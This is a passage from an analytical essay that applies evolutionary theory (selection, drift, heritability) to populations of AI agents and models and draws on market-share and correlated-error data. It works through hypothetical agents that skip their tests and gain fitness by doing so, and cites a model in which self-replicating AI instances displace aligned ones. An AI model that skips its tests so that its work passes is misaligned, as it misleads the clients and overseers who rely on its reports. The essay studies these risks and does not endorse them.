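Now suppose that one agent in every 1,000 belongs to a new variant that skips its tests. Where the variant came from makes no difference to the calculation. The easiest quantity to follow is the odds, the number of agents that skip tests divided by the number that run them. The odds start at 1/999 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. A share of 99% means odds of 99, so the variant needs

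t = ln(99 × 999) / ln(1.1) ≈ 120.7

or 121 generations. If skipping tests doubled an agent's fitness, ln(2) would replace ln(1.1), and the variant would pass 99% in 17 generations.

The table follows the variant with the 10% advantage. It counts only heritable differences in the opportunity for selection, and the last column gives the rise in the variant's share over the next generation.

| Share that skip tests | Generation reached | Selection gradient | Opportunity for selection | Response (percentage points) |
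|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | before the variant | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 50 | 0.099 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 73 | 0.095 | 0.0023 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 121 | 0.091 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The gradient falls only slightly as the variant spreads, because relative fitness is fitness divided by mean fitness, and the mean rises. But the response is tiny while the variant is rare, as it was with the two base models. Someone who checked the market after 24 generations would find the variant still below 1% and might reasonably conclude that little was happening.

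Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, obtain a similar rule for AI types in a changing environment. Over many generations, the logarithm of the ratio between two types grows at the difference between their average log growth rates, with random fluctuations around that trend. In their model, "aligned" AI instances spend part of their resources on serving humans, and the other instances spend everything on their own replication. They simulate three cases in which humans stop restricting the second kind, and selection eventually favours aligned shares of 48%, 20% and 38%. But the average aligned share stays at 87% or above over the first 50 AI generations, and it typically takes between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to its final value.

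The simulated populations start with up to 101 types, so there is variation for selection to act on, but selection is slow because the types differ little in growth rate. The uniform software market does not change because no agent skips tests, even though doing so would be rewarded. A new variant that fully exploited the available reward would spread much faster in the software market than in the simulated populations.

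Uniformity may even increase the pressure if conditions keep changing. Kopp and Matuszewski review models in which selection favours a single trait value that moves steadily. The population falls behind, and the gradient gets steeper as the gap widens, until the population evolves as fast as its target moves. Lande's equation then gives a gradient equal to the target's speed divided by the heritable variance, so a population with half the variance needs twice the gradient to keep up. With no variance, the gap keeps growing. If markets for agents behave like this, a long period of uniformity would give the first variant to close the gap a larger advantage, closer to the 17-generation case than to the 121-generation one. Whether they do is quite uncertain, because the models assume a single best value and fitness that declines smoothly on either side of it.

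Reducing the reward also limits selection, and this works even if the agents don't all stay the same. Shuster and colleagues simulated pest control in a rat-like mammal. Poisons and sterilising treatments stop affected animals from having any more offspring, so animals that don't respond to them have an enormous advantage. Contraceptives that only reduce litters still let affected animals reproduce, which in the simulations lowered the opportunity for selection on non-responsiveness to about the level expected by chance. Clients in the software market would similarly lower the selection gradient by checking the tests.

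### Chance among a few lineages

The calculation of 121 generations assumes that the variant's share follows its expected path. This assumption is safe in a market of a million agents, where a share of 1 in 1,000 means that a thousand agents carry the variant. In a market of a thousand agents, the same share is a single agent, which clients could easily drop before anyone copies it.

Traulsen and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a variant eventually takes over. If k of N individuals belong to a variant with constant relative fitness r, the probability is

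φ = (1 − r^(−k)) / (1 − r^(−N))

For a variant with no advantage, the formula reduces to k/N, the variant's starting share. The table applies the formula to variants that start with a single individual.

| Fitness relative to the others | Takes over, 1 of 4 | Takes over, 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 21% | practically 0% |
| equal | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10% higher | 29% | 9% |
| doubled | 53% | 50% |

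A 10% advantage makes a takeover about 90 times as likely as it would be by luck alone in a population of a thousand, but raises the probability only from 25% to 29% in a population of four.

As a rule of thumb in population genetics, selection outweighs drift when a variant's advantage s is well above 1/Nₑ, and chance dominates when s is well below it. The effective population size Nₑ is the size of an idealised population, in which individuals reproduce independently and with equal chances, that would drift as much as the real one. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) uses a similar condition for imitation models, treating selection as weak when the number of individuals times the intensity is far below 1. With four independent lineages, the threshold is an advantage of 25%. The 10% advantage is below this threshold, and the doubling is well above it.

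Counting agents can greatly overstate Nₑ. Lo and Zhao note that AI instances of one lineage may share weights, training infrastructure and computing resources, so a single failure can affect all of them. As an example of scale, they cite roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at the same time on one mathematical problem in September 2026. A lawsuit, a price rise or a model's retirement can also affect every agent on a base model at once. If three or four firms supply the base models for a million agents, the effective number of base-model lineages may be closer to four than to a million. The effective number is much larger for system prompts, because thousands of customers choose them separately.

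Formulas for large populations are inaccurate with so few lineages. In a very large population, a single new copy with a small advantage s takes over with a probability of about s. For a 10% advantage, that is roughly 10%, whereas the full formula for four lineages gives 29%. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) shows that the approximation also depends on whether one first lets the advantage shrink or the population grow. In the formula above, shrinking the advantage first gives 1/N, and growing the population first gives s.

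Drift also removes variation, even without selection. In a large population, the Hawks and Doves from Grafen's example could coexist indefinitely at half each. Traulsen and colleagues find that in a finite population without mutation, one type always takes over eventually, although this may take an extremely long time if selection strongly favours the mixture. With only a few lineages and weak selection, the mixture could disappear quickly.

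The results for four lineages are at best a rough guide to the AI industry. Firms plan ahead, imitate each other and sometimes merge, and no published model appears to treat their market shares as drift. But the results do show that slow selection doesn't guarantee safety. If four lineages are equally fit, a harmful trait found in only one has a 25% chance of becoming universal by drift, without being favored by selection. Even if the trait made its lineage 10% less fit, the chance would be 21%.

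## Which differences between AI agents are inherited

Fisher's theorem and Lande's equation both leave out differences between individuals that descendants do not inherit. An agent may succeed because of its base model or its prompt, but also because of its customers, the notes it has saved, or luck on a particular day. Whoever copies an agent can often choose which of these advantages the copy inherits, whereas an animal can't choose what it passes on to its offspring. The heritable share of the variance among agents therefore depends partly on how people make copies.

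### Resemblance between an agent and its copies

Heritability measures how closely descendants resemble their parents, compared with the rest of the population. Suppose an agent's fitness has two parts,

w = g + e

where g is the effect of everything that goes into a copy and e is the effect of everything else. A copy has the same g as its original but a new e. If the two values of e are unrelated to each other and to g, the covariance between the fitness of originals and the fitness of their copies is simply Var(g). Plotting the copies' fitness against the originals' then gives a line with the slope

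h² = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(e))

This slope is the heritability, written h². If agents that are 0.10 fitter than average have copies that are 0.03 fitter than average, the heritability of fitness is 0.3.

The slope is too high when originals and copies share advantages that don't come from copying. For example, a retailer with loyal customers might run one agent in its French shop and a copy in its German shop. Both will do well because of those customers, but a struggling retailer that uses the same agent may gain nothing from it.

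Heritability also depends on the population. If all agents share a single base model, each passes on its weights without error, but the weights add nothing to heritable variance because they are identical in every agent. The weights can therefore matter least to selection even though they are the layer copied most faithfully.

Hendrycks sets a much lower bar. He holds that AI systems meet the condition of inheritance as long as there is some similarity between one generation and the next, and notes that the Price equation requires no more than that. This is a reasonable test of whether selection can act at all, but it doesn't measure how fast. Populations with heritabilities of 0.01 and 0.90 both pass, although the second responds 90 times as much to the same selection differential.

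### The layers of an agent

An agent has several layers, and which ones are preserved depends on how it is copied. The table compares three common cases: an owner starts another instance of an agent, a rival copies the agent but runs it on a different base model, and an owner moves an existing agent to a new base model.

| Layer | Owner starts another instance | Rival copies it onto another model | Owner changes the base model |
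|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | kept | lost | lost |
| Post-training | kept | lost | lost |
| Adapter | kept | lost | lost |
| System prompt | kept | kept, if the rival can read it | kept |
| Scaffold code | kept | kept, if the rival can get it | kept |
| Stored memory | owner's choice | usually lost | usually kept |
| Current conversation | usually lost | lost | usually lost |
| Random draws | lost | lost | lost |

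Pretraining is the long first round of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Customers who rent a model get the results of both and can't separate them. Developers who download an open-weight model can sometimes start from the pretrained version and do their own post-training, so two models derived from it can share the same pretraining but differ in post-training.

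An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for a particular task while leaving the original weights unchanged. It is a file, so it is easy to copy, but it normally works only with the model it was trained on.

The system prompt is plain text, so it can be copied exactly. It will run on almost any model, although its effect may change. But rivals usually can't see it, because companies tend to keep their prompts on their own servers. A rival who sees only the agent's behaviour has to guess the instructions, and the guess becomes a new variant that imperfectly resembles the original. Imitators in the simulation of 512 users faced a similar obstacle.

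Scaffold code is also easy to duplicate, but it may depend on things outside the agent. The first customer-service agent reads the shop's order records, so a shop that keeps its records in another format, or on paper, can copy the code and still not get the benefit.

Stored memory consists of the notes, summaries and customer preferences that a scaffold saves between sessions. The owner can give a new instance all, some or none of it. A rival will rarely get any, since much of it is private customer information.

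The current conversation is the text that the scaffold sends to the model with each request during a session. It normally disappears at the end of the session, unless the scaffold saves a summary to memory. Some scaffolds split a running agent into several, each starting with the conversation so far. In that case the conversation is as heritable as a prompt, but only for the few minutes that the agents exist.

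Random sampling accounts for much of the remaining difference between runs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the program usually draws one at random, so identical agents can respond differently to the same request. A copy of an agent makes its own draws, so it doesn't inherit these differences. Developers can record the random numbers and replay a run, but a sequence that happened to work well in one conversation doesn't help in the next.

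### A new base model under an old prompt

Suppose the provider of the first customer-service agent retires its base model. The company changes the name of the model in its code and leaves the rest alone. The refund rule, the tools and the saved notes carry over to the new agent. The old weights do not, and neither does anything the old model learned in post-training. Inheritance breaks in one layer and continues in another. (If the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, the break is only partial.)

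An agent has two lines of descent. Developers derive its weights from earlier models, and customers derive its prompt from earlier prompts. Where the weights are public, researchers can measure how closely fine-tuned models resemble the models they came from.

Whether the prompt keeps its advantage after the model changes depends on how prompt and model interact. Suppose that on the old model, agents with the refund prompt had a fitness of 1.06 and agents with the voucher prompt had 1.00. If the new model adds 0.05 to both, the gap is unchanged and selection still favors the refund prompt. But the new model might be much better at persuading customers to accept vouchers, which could raise the voucher prompt's fitness to 1.09 while the refund prompt's stays at 1.06. Selection would then favor the voucher prompt, and the population's average fitness would be lower because the refund prompt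 had spread under the old model.

Providers sometimes update a model for all their customers at once, which may shift the average behaviour of agents overnight without any agent having spread at another's expense. In the Price equation, this shift is part of E(wδ), the average difference between descendants and parents, not the covariance that measures selection.

### Johannsen's beans

In 1903, the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen published the classic test of selection without heritable differences. He used beans that fertilise themselves, so all the descendants of a single plant have nearly the same genes. Johannsen called these descendants a pure line. Roll-Hansen (2009) explains in *Sources of Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype Theory* that he chose pure lines to test Francis Galton's law that the offspring of exceptional parents are exceptional too, but less so.

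Selection for seed weight worked in an ordinary mixed crop. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, Johannsen started with 5,000 seeds and planted 25 of the smallest, 25 of the largest and 100 of average weight. On average, the large seeds produced heavier offspring than the small ones.

LON-CAPA's *The Behaviour of Genes in Populations*, a teaching text, reproduces a larger set of Johannsen's figures. Parent beans in the lightest class, around 20 centigrams, had offspring that averaged 43.8 centigrams, while those in the heaviest class, around 70, had offspring that averaged 56.0. The parents differed by about 50 centigrams and their offspring by 12.2, so the offspring inherited roughly a quarter of the difference.

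Johannsen then selected within pure lines, and in 1902, when he did this among the offspring of one plant, the average weights did not change. The beans in a pure line still varied in weight, partly because a pod's position on the plant affects how much nourishment its seeds receive. But a heavy bean from a well-placed pod had the same genes as its lighter siblings, and its offspring were no heavier than theirs. Peirson, in *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction*, reports that the weight of a plant's seeds could be predicted better from its group than from its mother plant. Johannsen later named the inherited type the genotype and the individual's actual qualities the phenotype.

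According to Roll-Hansen, Johannsen explained Galton's result by reasoning that Galton had worked with a mixture of several stable types. Choosing the heaviest individuals increased the share of the heavier types without changing the types themselves.

The statistician Karl Pearson dismissed the experiment as incompetent. George Udny Yule, who defended Johannsen against Pearson, still had doubts after three more generations of selection had given the same result. But Johannsen's practical conclusion has lasted. *Digitalizing breeding in plants*, a recent review, also attributes variation within a pure line to the environment and calls selection there meaningless. The conclusion has limits, because genes mutate even in a pure line. Johannsen himself presented a paper on such mutations in beans at a genetics conference in Paris in 1911.

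Running one agent many times produces the equivalent of a pure line. If 1,000 identical agents each attempt 100 tasks, with a 60% chance of success on every task, most will complete between 50 and 70, and the best will complete about 75. A company that knows only the scores might replace all its agents with copies of the best one. The selection differential would be about 15 tasks, which looks like very strong selection. But the copies will again complete 60 tasks on average in the next round, because the best agent differed from the others only by chance.

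If the agents did differ in ways that copies inherit, the heritability of their scores would depend on the number of tasks in the test. Suppose the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is a variance of 4. With 100 tasks, luck adds a variance of about 24, so the heritability is 4/28, or 14%. With 10,000 tasks, luck adds only 0.24, and the heritability is 94%. A company can test an agent 10,000 times if each task is cheap to run, whereas Johannsen could not grow the same bean that often. Selection among agents could therefore act on small inherited differences that chance variation would hide in most animal populations.

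### Inheriting what an agent has learned

Johannsen argued against what he called the transmission conception of heredity, in which parents pass their personal characteristics directly to their offspring. In his view, parents and offspring resemble each other because both develop from the same hereditary type. This view also fits agents that start every task with an empty memory, but not agents whose memory is copied to their descendants, because they can pass on whatever they learn directly.

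For example, one of the 1,000 identical agents might find, by luck, a quicker way to search a database. If its scaffold saves the method to a file and the company copies that file into new agents, they will be better than their predecessors. The agents began as a pure line, but selection among them now has an effect. The same happens if a developer fine-tunes the model on the transcripts of the most successful runs. Later agents don't inherit the luck, but they inherit its result because it is stored in the file or the model's weights, which are copied.

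*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out how this affects the speed of adaptation. In the model, individuals choose between two actions, and the environment determines which action succeeds in each generation. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing an action equals the probability that the action succeeds. After the environment changes, most lineages have the wrong shares and grow more slowly than they could.

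In what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behaviour is fixed, so the population can improve only as better-adapted lineages multiply. This can take arbitrarily long if lineages with the best behaviour are rare at the start. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn from the environment and pass on what they learn, so improvement no longer depends on rare lineages spreading. Lamarckian adaptation is faster if learning is effective enough.

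Learning alone does not make a difference between agents heritable. Lo and Zhao distinguish learning that only improves an individual's own performance from learning that its descendants inherit. An agent that works out a customer's preferences during a conversation and then forgets them has done only the first kind. If an agent has a memory, whether its descendants inherit what it learned may depend on whether the owner copies one folder.

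The monoculture argument is most convincing for agents with no lasting memory. Agents that share a model but keep and copy their memories will become less alike as they work, and some of the new differences will be heritable.

### Whole models as the unit of evolution

Another way to decide what counts as inheritance is to treat the trained model as the organism. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) does this to study which facts about the world a language model learns to distinguish. The organism is a complete model whose weights no longer change. It reproduces when developers fine-tune it, train its successor, or train another model to imitate it (distillation). Changes to the architecture, training data or post-training act as mutations.

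Dalla Riva classifies training as development, comparable to the growth of one organism, rather than as evolution. Gradient descent changes a model's weights in many small steps that reduce its errors, but these steps are not generations. In this scheme, selection acts after training, when people decide which finished models to keep, copy or build upon.

Prompts are also not part of the organism. Dalla Riva proves that a prompt can't expand the set of situations that a model with fixed weights can tell apart. The proof is short because the set is defined to include every distinction the model makes under any prompt. Adapters and fine-tuning change the weights in use, so the proof doesn't cover them.

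The theorem concerns what a model could do under some prompt, but each agent runs under a particular one. Two prompts can bring out different abilities of the same model, and one of the resulting agents may spread faster. So although this scheme treats all agents on one model as the same organism, that is not enough to defend the monoculture argument.

The theorem also holds fixed the text the model receives about the world, but scaffolds change that text. The customer-service agent with access to the order records can tell a delivered parcel from a lost one, while the other agent, running on the same weights, can't do so however well its owner writes the prompt.

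Dalla Riva needs several assumptions to apply the standard equations of population genetics to models. A model's fitness must depend on its own performance and not on which other models are present. Its chance of becoming a parent must be proportional to its fitness, and its descendants must inherit its way of representing the world, apart from mutations. The conditions in which models compete must also stay roughly constant for a while.

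Dalla Riva considers these assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets, and does not claim that the market satisfies them. That seems right, because a company usually builds its next model from its own previous one, even when a rival's is better, since it doesn't have the rival's weights. Engineers also design changes to correct the failures they find, and good ideas spread between laboratories that share no weights. Dalla Riva thinks such directed changes may only speed up the search for the same optimum, but that the equations fail if engineers change what the models are selected for.

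In one of Dalla Riva's laboratory experiments, tiny language models trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets. The inherited trait was a training recipe, the fraction of the code that kept its brackets. Models trained without brackets could not tell valid code from code with its brackets shuffled, and scored about zero on a measure of that ability. The score was 0.46 when 10% of the code had brackets and 0.78 when all of it did. When Dalla Riva selected models for this ability, the average fraction of code with brackets rose from 47% to 89% in 25 generations.

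In the experiment, selection worked on models that differed in an inherited recipe. Prompts and scaffolds were not inherited, so the experiment does not show how much selection could do among agents that share a model.

### Variance between and within base models

Both sources of variation fit into one calculation. The total variance in fitness is the variance between the averages of the base models, plus the average variance among agents on the same model. Suppose that people who copy an agent keep its base model, so that copies inherit the whole difference between models. Of the differences within a model, they inherit only a fraction h². The heritable variance is then

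V(heritable) = V(between) + h² × V(within)

In the earlier example, 90% of agents were on model A and 10% on model B, B had a 10% advantage, and the variance between models was 0.0009. All agents on the same model were equally fit. If they instead differ with a variance of 0.01 within each model, or a standard deviation of 0.1, agents on the same model typically differ from its average by about as much as the two models differ from each other. Both variances are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for real agents.

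The part within models is larger than the part between them if

h² × 0.01 > 0.0009

that is, if copies inherit more than 9% of the differences within a model.

| Inherited fraction of within-model differences | Heritable variance within models | Total heritable variance | Gain in mean fitness in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 3% | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 9% | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
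| 30% | 0.0030 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| 100% | 0.0100 | 0.0109 | 0.0108 |

Bonnet and colleagues attributed an average of 3% of the variance in fitness in wild animals to genes. If the same share of the variance within models were heritable, it would increase the total heritable variance by only a third. If the share were 30%, the total would more than quadruple.

The 9% threshold is the ratio of the two variances, so it depends on how agents are divided between the models. If half of them ran on B, the variance between models would be 0.0025 and the threshold 25%. If only 1% ran on B, the threshold would be about 1%. With a single base model, there is no variance between models, and all the heritable variance is within that model. Reducing the number of base models can therefore remove the variance of 0.0009 between models but not the variance of 0.01 within them.

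The calculation probably overstates the effect of the base models. Agents on B may do better partly because richer companies choose B and employ better engineers. Some of the difference between the averages would then come from scaffolds, or from the companies' customers, and a copy made elsewhere might not inherit it. A researcher could separate these causes by assigning the same agents to many different owners and comparing how well they spread. Experiments that evolve prompts on a single base model test the inherited differences within a model more directly.

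### What the third premise has to show

The third premise of the monoculture argument holds only if h² × V(within) is small. It could be small because agents on the same model are almost equally fit, or because their differences in fitness come mostly from customers, luck and other things that copies don't inherit.

The two customer-service agents have the same base model, so the model can't explain why one spreads faster than the other. This is true even though both owe most of their abilities to the model and couldn't write a sentence without it.

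The premise requires the inherited differences within models to be small in absolute terms, not just smaller than those between models. The second premise already makes the differences between models small, so a population could easily pass or fail that comparison with little effect on its overall rate of adaptation. In the example, selection within models adds no more than 0.0009 to mean fitness per generation only if copies inherit no more than about 9% of the differences. A company that tests its agents thoroughly and copies the best ones with their prompts, tools and memories could exceed that figure, while one that judges agents on a few tasks and starts each copy with an empty memory might not.

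## How uniform the population of agents is

The variance in fitness between base models depends on the share of agents running on each model and on how much the models differ in fitness. The second premise of the monoculture argument, that most agents run on a few base models, concerns only these shares. The available data on them are patchy, and most stop in early 2026.

### Base models behind well-known agents

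*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code, and five were browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents for office work. Almost all thirty relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only those three companies and some Chinese developers ran their own models.

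Nine of the thirty products let customers choose between models from different providers, so a better model could spread through these agents quickly.

The Index counts products, not running agents, so a product with millions of users counts the same as one with a few thousand. It also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, and agents that companies use only internally. To qualify, a product had to be widely searched for, or its developer had to be worth at least a billion dollars or be prominent in AI safety or transparency schemes. A product from a small firm with an unusual model would rarely have met any of these. The Index therefore supports the second premise for well-known agents, but it doesn't give each family's share of the population.

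### The effective number of base models

A simple count of base models is misleading if nearly all agents use one of them. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, applied to downloads of open models. One divided by this sum is the effective number of base models. If pᵢ is the share of agents that run on model i,

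N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Four models with equal shares have an effective number of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the agents and the others have 1% each, the effective number is 1.06. The sum of the squared shares is the probability that two agents picked at random run on the same model.

For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights. They counted the new derivatives (fine-tunes and other adaptations of a base model) that developers published each month. The Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. By then Meta's Llama family had 11%, Google's models had about 10%, and all other developers together had about 10%. The squares of the three largest shares add up to 0.498, and the remaining developers add at most 0.01, so the effective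 number was about 2.

Lambert and Brand also report shares of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. These shares cover only open models and are measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The table's "at most" figures use only the leading developers' shares, because including smaller developers can only lower the effective number.

| What the shares measure | Date | Leading developers | Effective number |
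|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives | December 2023 | Mistral 57% | at most 3.1 |
| New derivatives | August 2024 | Meta 44% | at most 5.2 |
| New derivatives | February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Meta 11%, Google about 10% | about 2.0 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | June 2025 | DeepSeek 76% | at most 1.7 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | January 2026 | DeepSeek 31%, Xiaomi 27% | at most 5.9 |

Concentration was high at most of these dates, but the leader kept changing. Qwen's odds, its share of new derivatives divided by everyone else's, grew 220-fold in 25 months, or about 24% a month. In the hypothetical software market, the odds of the variant that skips its tests grew by 10% a generation. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Qwen's rise combines selection with new variation. Alibaba kept releasing new models, including Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen 3 in April 2025. But Qwen's rise shows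 that a population with few base models can replace most of them within about two years.

Shares of use on OpenRouter changed even faster. Meta had 37% of the tokens in January 2025 and had dropped out of the monthly top ten by August. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December 2025 and had 27% by January 2026.

These are imperfect measures of which models agents run on. Many derivatives never become part of an agent, and Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its customers and choice of models are unrepresentative. Hugging Face download counts are also distorted because automated software repeatedly downloads some models without putting them to real use.

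The effective number also depends on what counts as one base model. Qwen 3 alone includes 66 models, from some that run on a laptop to others that need a data centre. If Qwen's 69% were divided equally among ten models, the effective number would be about 13 instead of 2. The larger figure may be more relevant for selection, because Qwen models of different sizes differ in price, speed and ability.

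### What concentration does to the variance

The effective number can be converted into an expected variance. Suppose the fitnesses of the available base models have variance s² and are unrelated to the models' shares. The mean fitness of the population is then a weighted average of independent values, and its own variance is s²Σpᵢ². Subtracting this from s² gives the variance between base models that one should expect among the agents:

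V(between) = s² × (1 − 1/N)

With an effective number of models of 10, the population keeps 90% of the variance it would have if agents were spread over very many models, and with 2 it still keeps half. The variance falls to about a tenth when the effective number is 1.1, for example when 95% of the agents use one model and 5% use another.

The upper limit on the variance changes even less. If the fittest and least fit models differ by 0.10, the variance can't exceed 0.0025, the value for two equally common models, however many models there are. If Qwen's derivatives had a 69% share and were 10% fitter than all the others, the variance would be 0.69 × 0.31 × 0.01, or 0.0021.

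The second premise appears to be true for families of models, but it supports the argument much less than one might expect. But the formula may overstate the remaining variance, because a model's share is probably related to its fitness. If users have already abandoned the worst models, those still in use will be more similar to each other than models in general.

### Errors that models share

Models from different companies might also be so similar that it hardly matters which one an agent uses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers from two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. (Any two accurate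 models agree on most questions simply because both are right.)

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. Part of the excess could come from the questions, since some wrong answers seem plausible to almost anyone, but some pairs agreed far more than others. After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when different companies had built them.

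Later studies find an even weaker link between a model's maker and its errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents in financial markets and finds that a shared provider does not predict correlated errors. Two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two less capable models from the same company. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme values, and models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike. In a small test of automated fact-checking, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Google model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than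 two Qwen models of different sizes did.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also call company and family labels weak proxies for independence, citing Kim and colleagues and one other study. To look for a better proxy, they collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together rather than separately. A large saving means that the texts share patterns. They removed the part of the measure that depended only on how often each character occurred.

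The compression-based distance predicted which models would fail together on ten unrelated tests. Shared failure, corrected for chance, averaged 0.167 among the closest pairs and 0.086 among the most distant. When pairs were grouped by similarity in meaning instead, the two averages were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139). The compression measure explains only a small part of the differences between pairs, but the results suggest that models can say similar things and still fail independently.

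In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations between their errors averaged 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters and describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

That description is probably too strong. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so on any question the same outcome is subtracted from all three models' forecasts. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer close to 50% would have errors near −0.5 when the outcome was yes and near +0.5 when it was no. Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated, even if the small differences in their forecasts were independent.

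Correlated errors also reduce the value of consulting several models. If n models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for nine models that judged 1,000 items, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6. These figures resemble the effective number of base models but measure something else. Nine equally popular models have an effective number of 9 even if they always make the same mistakes.

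Newer versions have replaced many of the models in these studies, including all three that Spiro tested and the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models in Kim and colleagues' sample. Tieman and Markou tested newer models, such as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI has also since replaced. The exact correlations may therefore be out of date. If more capable models do make more similar errors, current models could be more alike than those in the earlier studies.

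### Similarity in open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests allow only a few wrong answers, while most agent work is open-ended. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, compared more than 70 models on open-ended requests. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The paper reported that nearly all 1,250 fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers typically scored above 0.8 for similarity, where 1 means practically the same text. Answers from different models were often similar too.

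Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones instead of two clusters. Of 750 answers, 80% used the river and 14% the weaver, and some used several metaphors. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving.

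Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which scored about 0.11 for similarity. They point out that any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and a vocabulary. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical score was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. But humans have long compared time to a river, and neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

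Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a small change in the prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, made the answers more varied. The most common idea became less dominant, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. Some of the sameness in these experiments therefore comes from giving every model the same plain prompt, which companies that write their own prompts would not do.

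Programs can also be similar in one respect and varied in another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI coding assistants standardise the style and details of programs but not the general approach to a problem. For example, many more programs now use 42 to seed their random number generators, but this choice is arbitrary, and programs that share it may have nothing else in common.

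### Similar answers and unequal fitness

None of these studies measured fitness. Users choose agents for more than their answers, so two agents that give identical answers can still spread at very different rates. Customers have a reason to copy one agent and drop the other if the first costs half as much per task, answers in two seconds instead of thirty, or goes offline less often.

Price and convenience seem to affect which open models people use. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and easier to build into other software. Automated testing inflates the small models' download counts, so the difference in actual use is probably smaller. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had about as many downloads as all the models of six competing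 companies, including OpenAI and Mistral.

Two models can differ in quality even when their errors are perfectly correlated. Suppose one model fails on 10% of tasks, and a second fails on those tasks in the same way and on another 10% as well. Kim and colleagues' measure would put their agreement at 100%, because it covers only the tasks on which both models fail. But customers would notice that the second model fails twice as often and prefer the first. Their choice would depend on the tasks on which only one model succeeds, which the measure leaves out.

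A high correlation between models' errors is weak evidence that selection is slow, but better evidence about which traits selection can change. If all the available models deceive users in the same situations, customers who switch models because of price will not change how often agents deceive.

### Brands that hide a shared model

A market can also look more varied than it is. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, offers its own agents, called Breeze, but according to Staufer and colleagues, these run only on OpenAI's models. Someone comparing Breeze with another company's agent might be comparing two scaffolds on the same model.

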